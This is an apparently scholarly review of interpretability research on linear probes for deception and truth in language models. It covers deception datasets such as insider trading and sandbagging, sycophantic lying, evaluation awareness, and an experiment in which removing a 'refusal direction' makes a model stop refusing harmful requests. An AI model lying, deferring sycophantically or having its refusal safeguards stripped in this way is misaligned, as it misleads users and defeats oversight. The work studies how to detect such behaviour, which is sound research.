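Several groups have tried to stop probes from learning the peculiarities of their training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, have the model answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They average the activations for each character and compute the principal components of the averages. A probe then uses only a reply's position along the first three components, instead of thousands of activation entries. In Llama 3.2 3B, this improved transfer for most pairs of training and test datasets, although some probes did worse on their own dataset.

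The method did not carry over to Llama 3.3 70B. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes on the three components had a mean AUROC of 0.639 on new datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes on the full activations. A simpler direction, the difference between the mean activations of the same deceptive and honest characters, scored 0.832, and 0.916 after they added ten characters who admit or deny knowing something. In Qwen 2.5 72B, however, this extended direction scored only 0.453, below the 0.559 of the ordinary probes.

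Two results also cast doubt on whether the direction represents deception. In Llama, it scored 0.721 on the denials with identical wording, within the range of random directions. When the researchers left out the dataset of denied knowledge, a direction that contrasted flatterers with blunt critics transferred better than the extended one (0.936 against 0.917), although it involved no deceptive characters.

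Yoo and Skapars select components differently. They compute the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations in Llama 3.1 8B and show a language model the replies that score highest and lowest along each one. The language model describes the contrast and rates how likely it is to apply in other settings. They train the probe on the 19 components that received the top rating. For comparison, they choose components using labels from the test dataset to estimate the best possible selection.

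| Test dataset | Full activations | Selected by a language model | Selected with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The selection closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The last column shows that role-play data can produce a fairly good sandbagging probe if one knows which components to use. The language model's descriptions only partly identified those components. The experiment covers one model and one training dataset.

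A third remedy is to vary the style of the training examples. In Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles not used in training. This is the largest recovery of the three remedies, but it applies to changes of style. Kumar also found that probes failed to transfer between domains of deception, and attributes this to how the model represents those domains rather than to a poor choice of layer.

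## Ying et al. 2026: general and specific truth directions

Deception probes often fail on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. The model may represent truth separately in different situations, or it may have a general truth direction that the probe did not learn from its training data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that these failures cannot show which explanation is right, and that models have both general and specific truth directions.

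For example, probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even when the activations contain a direction that works for both. Even when a probe transfers successfully by following a general direction, the model may also have directions that track truth in only one domain, such as facts about fictional characters. According to the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, some truth directions work in all domains, some in several and some in just one.

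### Statements, sycophancy and inverted expectations

To test this, Ying and colleagues assembled ten datasets. Five contain true and false statements of different types. For four of these, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true claims per dataset and a false version of each claim, and the researchers removed poor examples by hand. The fifth, which covers ethical judgments, comes from an existing dataset.

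| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | (Telling a jury the correct information) "This is not wrong." | (The same action) "This is wrong." |

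The first four types appear as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact". The model did not write these replies itself.

The sycophancy dataset does use the model's own replies. The researchers first ask a multiple-choice question on a scientific subject and treat the answer as the model's belief. Suppose it answers D. They then ask again, adding a biography in which the user claims to be an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, and names an answer. If the user names A and the model switches to A, the reply counts as a sycophantic lie. If the user names D and the model answers D, the reply counts as honest. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

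Probably not all of these switches are lies. Llama 3.3 70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was unsure or its first answer was wrong. A model that honestly defers to an expert would show the same pattern, and after switching it would no longer represent its first answer as true.

The expectation-inverted dataset pairs ordinary true and false statements with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A true statement breaks this instruction, and the dataset labels it a lie.

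| Instruction | Reply | True? | Follows the instruction? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a fact | Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | Yes | Honest |
| Tell me a fact | Berlin is the capital of France. | No | No | Lie |
| Pretend you're dishonest | Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | No | Lie |
| Pretend you're dishonest | Berlin is the capital of France. | No | Yes | Honest |

These labels are odd, because a model that represents Paris as the capital of France and says so is honest, whatever the prompt. The dataset instead tests whether a probe detects that a statement is true or that it is what the user asked for. The two coincide in the first two rows.

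The remaining three datasets are the insider-trading, sandbagging and role-play tests used for the 2025 deception probe.

### Transfer and joint training

The main experiments used logistic regression probes on layer 33 activations of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, averaged over the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five statement types also transferred well to the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. Transfer to the three deception tests was uneven.

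Probes trained on the statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The sycophancy result was similar when the researchers kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, so the low score does not depend on cases where the user was right.

A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five statement types. This is well below chance, so the probe had learned something related to truth, but with the opposite sign. Jayabahu (2026) likewise argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a score below chance does not show that a model has lost the information.

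In the other direction, a probe that tracked only truth would score near 0 on the expectation-inverted data, and one that tracked only compliance would score near 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither, possibly because the instruction changed how the model represents the statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that even a simple instruction to evaluate correctness significantly changed the geometry of truth directions and how well probes generalised.

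Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. But they tested the probe on new examples from the same datasets, so the result does not show that it would work on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

A direction can also work in several domains without corresponding to anything they share. Suppose that true and false statements have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one domain, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. A probe trained on the first domain has the direction (1, 0) and gives every statement in the second a score of 0. The direction (1, 1) perfectly separates true from false statements in both domains, but it is the sum of two unrelated directions.

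### Comparing probes by variance

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For most pairs of domains it was close to zero, even where transfer was excellent. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) √(w_B · Σw_B))

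Here w_A and w_B are the weight vectors of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over the test data. The formula gives little weight to differences between the probes along directions in which the activations hardly vary, because those differences hardly affect the probes' scores. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions. The ordinary cosine also counts the remaining directions, which are mostly noise.

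Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with a variance of 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

| Two probes | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.80 | (1 − 0.09) / 1.09 = 0.83 |
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | (−1 + 100) / 101 = 0.98 | (−1 + 1) / 2 = 0 |

The probes in the first row point in nearly opposite directions, but their scores for a typical activation such as (1, 0.1) are similar, at 1.3 and 0.7. The probes in the second row point in almost the same direction, but their scores are uncorrelated.

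In a linear fit across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and one trained on the test domain accounted for 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because w_A · Σw_B is the covariance of those scores. If one probe ranks the test data almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first probe's will also rank the data well. This makes the high figure less surprising.

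Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let s be the distance between the mean scores of true and false examples, divided by the standard deviation within each class. If the classes are equally large, the scores are normally distributed and the reference probe separates the classes very well, then

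AUROC = Φ(s / √2) and cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both curves flatten as s grows, and the two bends largely cancel.

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine | (AUROC − 0.5) / cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

In their experiments, R² stayed above 0.93 across three models, several layers, and datasets unrelated to truth. It fell to 0.79 for difference-of-means probes, which the proof does not cover.

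The measure describes transfer well, but it can't be used to predict whether a probe will catch an unfamiliar kind of lie. Computing it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples of that lie, and anyone who has those examples can measure the first probe's AUROC on them directly. Ying et al. suggest finding the second direction with CCS instead, which needs no labels but has its own problems.

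### Erasing directions in turn

To find directions that work in only one domain, Ying and colleagues remove the shared ones first. They call the procedure Stratified INLP, after an older method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from the activations, and train another on what remains. Five rounds give five perpendicular general directions.
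2. Do the same for groups of domains that may still share directions, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements.
3. Train probes on each domain separately, again removing every direction found.

The first general direction classified between 85% of logical statements and all of the insider-trading replies correctly, and the next four also did well in every domain. The directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain but mostly close to chance in others. (The main text lists 14 shared directions that were removed before the last step, while a figure in the appendix gives 21.)

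These results show that a model can contain truth information specific to one domain, even when an ordinary probe trained on that domain transfers well. They are weaker evidence that the general directions represent a common concept. If the model had several separate truth signals for each domain, joint training could combine a different set of them in each round.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover a given label. The researchers erased the truth label for one domain of statements, then trained new probes on each of the other domains. These probes still worked in their own domains, but some failed to transfer to domains where transfer had worked before the erasure. The transfers that failed varied with the domain erased, so the erased directions must have been shared by some domains and not others. In a mathematical model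 fitted to all the transfer scores, most of the information was in directions shared by three to six domains.

This is the best evidence for the middle of the spectrum, although it comes from one layer of the 70B model. Poulis and colleagues report that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning, so other layers might give different results.

### Steering and belief

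Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect answers in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. Then they added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. This means the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one rose by about 5% with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The domain-specific directions that raised the difference did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers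 more likely, but increased the probability of the wrong one more.

These effects are small, and the paper does not compare them with random directions. The test also favoured the specific directions, many of which came from datasets of factual statements. The general direction came from a mixture that included sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A fairer comparison would also measure whether the general direction changes how often the model gives in to a user or lies in role-play.

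Even so, the results are a reason not to call the general direction "the model's belief". Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief include uniformity and use. The general direction meets the uniformity criterion because it works across domains, but this experiment found no sign that the model uses it to give correct answers. The specific directions show some signs of use but lack uniformity. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, with only the specific ones influencing the output. They define truth directions by what a probe can decode, which leaves open whether any of these directions represents a belief.

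The labels are also a problem, because a probe that succeeds on all ten datasets must classify "Paris is the capital of France" as honest after one instruction and as a lie after another. Its output must therefore depend on both the instruction and whether the model represents the sentence as true, much as the CCS probes in the "Banana" experiment used a combination of two features.

A broadly trained probe could still help detect lies. Ying and colleagues recommend training the probe on data that is as varied as possible, but warn that it may miss new kinds of deception.

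### Sycophancy after post-training

Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lying. The failure was less severe in base models.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes for sycophancy and for the other types of truth also pointed in more similar directions in the base models. The researchers infer that post-training pushes the representation of sycophantic lying away from other forms of truth. A 3B Llama model showed the same pattern. Two Qwen 2.5 models showed it only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights, so in those models the result depends on how one fits the probe.

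A lower AUROC does not necessarily mean that the representation changed. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows this with small networks trained to combine the results of several studies. On a new kind of data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest R² achievable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before.

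Something similar could affect the comparison of base and post-trained models. Ying and colleagues do not say whose sycophantic replies the base models were tested on. If each model was tested on its own replies, the two sets may differ in difficulty. If the base models were tested on the post-trained models' replies, they were classifying text they had not written. The base models generally did better throughout the network, so the result is at least not specific to one layer.

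### Cause or accompaniment

Ying and colleagues propose that the shift may explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence so far shows only that the shift and the sycophancy occur together. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work for the difference in behaviour and report no sycophancy rate for the base models on their own questions. They also did not reverse the shift to see whether the model would give in less often. Training a model to agree with users could produce both the sycophancy and the shift, without either causing the other.

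Comparing only the start and end of post-training also does not show when the shift happened. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled during preference optimisation. If the geometry shifted at a different stage, that shift is less likely to have caused the increase.

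Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, provide causal evidence about sycophantic agreement itself. They used questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. One layer at a time, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the same question without the user's opinion. The correct answer began to return when they did this at around layer 12. In a control without an opinion, they swapped the letters of two answers so that the correct letter changed. The same replacement then had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. Information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before this retrieval starts.

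A small group of attention heads carries this information. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different group of heads suppressed the original answer.

On this account, the user's opinion redirects the search for an answer, and when the model defers to the user, it may never retrieve the correct answer. That could also explain why truth probes miss sycophancy, since the model's output may not conflict with what it has computed. But Chen and colleagues did not study base models, so their results do not show what post-training changed.

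Other work supports a distinction between truth and sycophancy but differs on where sycophancy arises. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports limited overlap between a sycophancy direction and known truthfulness directions. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël attributes sycophancy in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models mainly to a single MLP weight matrix rather than a group of attention heads.

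There may also be more than one kind of sycophancy. Baez and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model gives in to the user about facts and tested them on cases where it gives in about opinions, then did the reverse. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC was only 0.06 to 0.07 lower across the two kinds than within one kind, but in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.22 to 0.30 lower. A shift found with factual questions in Llama models may therefore not extend to sycophancy about opinions, or to other model families.

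## Base and post-trained models compared

Ying and colleagues found that post-training moved sycophantic lying away from other forms of truth. The influential superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that post-training should otherwise change little of what a model represents. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a truth probe should work about as well after post-training as before, even if the model's answers change a lot.

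Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis on replies rather than activations. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. People then compared its replies to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with human feedback, in 65%. A little fine-tuning can therefore bring out much of what a base model can do. But *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies don't measure how much of alignment is superficial. The hypothesis is also loosely worded, since a model could keep all its knowledge but encode it differently.

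### The truth direction after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a supervised fine-tuned version and with Meta's final instruct model, and did the same for Mistral 7B. In each model, their probe for truth was the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They tested the probe on each of six topics after training it on the other five.

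They then applied the base model's probe to the activations of the instruct model. They also steered the instruct model with each direction while it labelled statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". The steering columns below show how much each direction changed P("TRUE") − P("FALSE") in Llama, as a share of the largest possible change.

| Statements | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
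|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Diverse facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The largest accuracy gap was 3.8 points in Llama and 4.7 in Mistral, and the base model's probe was more accurate in both cases. Steering with the base direction worked about as well as steering with the instruct model's own direction. The directions from the three Llama versions also had very high cosine similarity. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training generally preserves the internal representation of truthfulness.

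That is well supported for these statements, but a probe from the base model can find only what the instruct model has kept, not anything new. Another of their experiments used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, here from a different checkpoint. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops additional ones.

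Other researchers already use this kind of transfer. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores the attention heads of a base model for truthfulness and reuses the scores in its fine-tuned descendants, including models that also process images. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits truth probes to an unmodified model and applies them unchanged to fine-tuned versions. It first checks that probes trained on three topics work on a fourth, but this can't show that the direction still tracks truth after fine-tuning.

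### The refusal direction

Du and colleagues got a very different result for refusal. They took the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and removed this direction from the model at every layer and token. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". These are the shares of requests that the Llama instruct model refused:

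| Direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| From the instruct model | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| From the fine-tuned model | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| From the base model | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The instruct model's own direction controls its refusals almost completely, while the base model's direction hardly affects them. In the base model, however, adding the base direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, though the rate was already low.

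Gemma 2 9B showed the same contrast. Removing the instruct model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 0.98 to zero, while removing the base model's direction left them at 0.87. In a small Qwen model, however, removing the base direction cut refusals from 0.85 to 0.13, and removing the model's own direction cut them to 0.04. Du and colleagues count this as a failed transfer too. That seems wrong for removal, though adding the base direction worked much less well than adding the model's own.

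The contrast between truth and refusal makes sense if post-training mostly changes what a model does with its information. Representing whether a statement is true helps a base model predict text, but a base model rarely has to refuse anything. The methods also took their directions from different positions, which later work suggests matters. The truth directions came from the end of a statement, whereas the refusal directions came from one of the last four tokens of the prompt, where the model is about to reply.

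### Comparing probes and answers on one scale

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what probes can decode with what the models answer, in six families of open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the answer score is log P("True") − log P("False"), averaged over both orders of naming the two options. Laubrock then measures how well the scores separate true from false statements with d′ ("d prime"), which comes from the psychology of perception:

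d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. For normally distributed scores, this is the earlier quantity s, the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a negative value means that the ranking is reversed.

This measure separates a model's preference for one answer from its ability to tell the classes apart. In a hypothetical example, two models have scores with a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

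| Model | Mean score, true statements | Mean score, false statements | Usual answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −4 | "False" | 1 |
| B | −4 | −3 | "False" | −1 |

Both models answer "False" almost every time, so both are right about half the time. Model A still tends to give "False" a lower score for true statements than for false ones, while model B tends to give it a higher score for true statements. Adding a constant to all the scores would change the answers but not d′.

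### Negated statements

The clearest results come from 748 public pairs of negated statements that Marks and Tegmark compiled, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock asked each model whether each statement was true or false, and trained a new probe for each checkpoint on activations at the last token of the prompt. With this many pairs, the highest possible d′ is 4.54, which means that all or nearly all pairs are in the right order.

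| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

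In the Apertus base model, the probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones. Supervised fine-tuning fully corrected the answers. At the same stage, OLMo 2's score improved from 0.80 to 3.36. The base versions of both models had answered "False" almost every time. The two Gemma 3 models show a similar pattern, but their base versions gave the two answer words only about a fifth to a quarter of the total probability, so their scores are less reliable. The answers of the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models needed no correction, and post-training made OLMo 3's slightly worse.

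Laubrock describes this as a change in readout, meaning that the base model represented the truth of the statement but turned it into the wrong answer. The probes' perfect scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a probe could rank them perfectly without using any representation of the negation, by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and reversing the result.

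A further test supports this worry. Laubrock trained probes on the affirmative versions of the statements and applied them to the negated ones. In the base models, the probes tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained the same way scored +0.69 and +3.05. So the activations at the last token did change, and in Apertus they encoded truth much more similarly across affirmative and negated statements. A probe trained on both kinds of statement would better show what the base models represented.

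For affirmative statements about diverse facts, post-training hardly changed the answers in most models. In the OLMo 2 base model, for example, the answers scored 1.79 and the probe scored 2.15. The model was limited mainly by what it knew, so using that knowledge better could not have improved its answers much.

### Where the repair arose

Laubrock used model stitching to find which layers cause a change. This method builds a hybrid model from the first layers of one checkpoint and the remaining layers of another. The hybrid can work without adjustment because both checkpoints started from the same pretrained weights.

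A hybrid model with its first 8 of 32 layers from the Apertus base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model still judged negated statements perfectly. With the first 12 layers from the base model, d′ fell to 1.33, and with the first 16 it fell to −0.94. The results for OLMo 2 also suggested that layers 9 to 16 matter most. The improvement on negated statements after fine-tuning therefore depends mainly on weights in the middle of the network, not on a final stage that only formats the answer.

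Activation patching can also show which tokens carry the change:

1. Run one checkpoint, the donor, on the prompt and store its activations after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other checkpoint, the recipient, on the same prompt, and replace its activations after that layer with the donor's, but only at selected tokens.
3. Let the recipient's remaining layers produce the answer, and measure d′ over many statements.

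Patching every token at once is the same as stitching at that layer. Laubrock reports the effect as

share transferred = (d′ patched − d′ recipient) / (d′ donor − d′ recipient)

On the 100 pairs used for this test, the OLMo 2 base model had a d′ of 0.34 and the fine-tuned model had a d′ of 3.09. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement at layer 12, its d′ rose to 2.59, closing 82% of the gap (2.25 / 2.75). The table gives the results for the four models with such a gap.

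| Model | Largest share from the statement's tokens | Share from the tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (32 layers) | 82% at layer 12 | 97% at layer 16 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (32 layers) | 23% at layers 12 and 14 | 96% at layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 19% at layer 11 | 97% at layer 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) | 45% at layer 12 | 100% at layer 20 |

The tokens after the statement contained only an instruction to answer with one word, ending in "Answer:". In Apertus, most of the repair appeared at these tokens. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed more than the readout. It first changed how the model represents the statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation correctly. This remained true when the statement came before the question, so the model did not need the task in context while processing the statement.

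The Gemma models are harder to interpret. In the 12B model, the tokens before the statement, which contain the question, accounted for 90% of the repair at layer 16. In the 4B model, inserting the post-trained model's activations for the statement into the base model helped only a little, but doing the reverse removed nearly all of the repair.

Patching shows where the difference between two checkpoints is at a given layer, but not where it was computed. By layer 16, attention has already moved information from the statement into the tokens after it, so patching those tokens transfers that information too.

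### Judging who wrote a text

In Laubrock's main experiment, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The texts, all in German, were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 passages from newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Post-training made the answers worse here, lowering d′ on the same prompt by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model at chance, a fall of this size would lower the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41.

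The change varied a lot between models and text types. Answers got worse in 14 of the 18 combinations, but only 8 of the 18 got worse with all three versions of the prompt that Laubrock tried. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, where Laubrock could follow the change stage by stage, it mostly appeared during supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found similar timing for a probe direction that represents whether the model is being tested. In Olmo models, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.83 between the base model and the post-trained checkpoints, but at least 0.998 among the post-trained checkpoints.

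The activations contained the information needed to judge authorship. Probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the summaries. But classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, with a d′ of 1.73 for the chats and an AUROC of at least 0.99 for the other two. The probes are therefore not evidence of a deeper concept of authorship; the models failed to use ordinary features of style.

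There was also no single direction for AI-written text. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, probes trained on the newspaper passages tended to rank the students' messages as more AI-like than the AI-written chats. A model that used the same cues to identify all AI writing could therefore do well on one kind of text and worse than chance on another. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI-written chats had fewer long words and adjectives than the students' messages.

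Laubrock also applied probes from the base models to the final models, and vice versa. At the tokens of the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 d′ at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it reached 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. New probes trained on the final models recovered much of this loss, but in four of the six families they still did worse than probes on the base model for at least one kind of text, so some of the information had become harder to decode there.

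Patching gave similar results. From layer 14 onwards, exchanging the activations of the text made no difference in OLMo 2 or Apertus, while exchanging those after the text transferred much or all of the change. In the lower layers of Apertus, exchanging the text's activations transferred part of the change. Stitching suggested that weights in the early layers were responsible, but some hybrids did better or worse than both source models. For example, a hybrid of the fine-tuned Apertus's first 8 layers and the base model's upper layers had a d′ of −0.50, below both the base model (0.43) and the fine-tuned one (−0.04).

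### Changing the training data

Post-training might help with negation and harm judgments of authorship partly because the training data cover judging whether statements are true but not judging who wrote a text. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. A sample of the Apertus data gave a similar result. The search used fixed patterns, so it could have missed requests with unusual wording.

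To test the explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts. The figures are d′ for the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
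| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on fewer than 2,000 correct labels was enough to make the model use information it already had. The same training pushed its answers on the chats below chance, because the features that mark AI text in news mark human text in the chats. Probes on the text itself still transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss in performance.

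Laubrock then took a probe for news authorship from the base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences from the same news texts reached 0.32 and 0.43. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can connect an answer to a feature that pretraining already produced. The result does not explain the original decline, because training on the conversations alone did not reproduce it.

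### Reconciling the two studies

The findings of Du and colleagues and of Laubrock seem to conflict partly because they concern different tokens. Du and colleagues took their truth directions at the end of the statement, according to their appendix, although the main text describes the last token of a longer prompt. Laubrock, who probed for authorship, also found that probes transferred well on tokens in the text, and that most of the loss occurred at the last token of the prompt.

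The prompts differed as well. Du and colleagues gave their models four correctly labeled examples before asking them to label statements. With these examples, the Llama and Mistral base models also did well on negated statements. Laubrock's base models received no examples in the main tests, so they had to infer how to answer from the question alone. Even within a single model, the prompt can change the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one set of arithmetic statements, and it transferred only weakly to factual statements without an instruction. When the prompt instructed the model to assess whether the statement was true, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.96.

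The type of statement may matter most. Du and colleagues tested their truth probes mainly on affirmative statements, and Laubrock found that OLMo 2 and Apertus judged simple affirmative statements almost perfectly before and after fine-tuning. Such a test could miss a change in one of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues described. Suppose the base model has the directions from the earlier example, with a general direction of (1, 0) and a polarity-sensitive direction of (0, 2), and fine-tuning shortens the polarity-sensitive direction to (0, 0.5).

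| Checkpoint | True affirmative statement | True negated statement | Base probe (1, 2), affirmative | Checkpoint's own affirmative probe, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 5 | −3 |
| Fine-tuned | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 2 | 0.75 |

False statements have the opposite activations and scores. The base model's probe classifies affirmative statements perfectly in both checkpoints, so a test like Du and colleagues' would find no change. When a probe is trained on each checkpoint's own affirmative statements, it misclassifies negated statements in the base model but classifies them correctly in the post-trained model, as happened in OLMo 2 and Apertus. Neither study measured the two directions, so this is only a possible explanation.

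Laubrock sees partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which seems fair. In these experiments, pretraining supplied most of the information, and fine-tuning mainly changed how the models used it. But the changes reached into the early and middle layers, and in OLMo 2 they altered the representation of the statement, so "superficial" poorly describes where post-training acts. The sycophancy result is also a reason for caution, because a probe for plain facts could transfer perfectly even if the representation of giving in to a user shifts.

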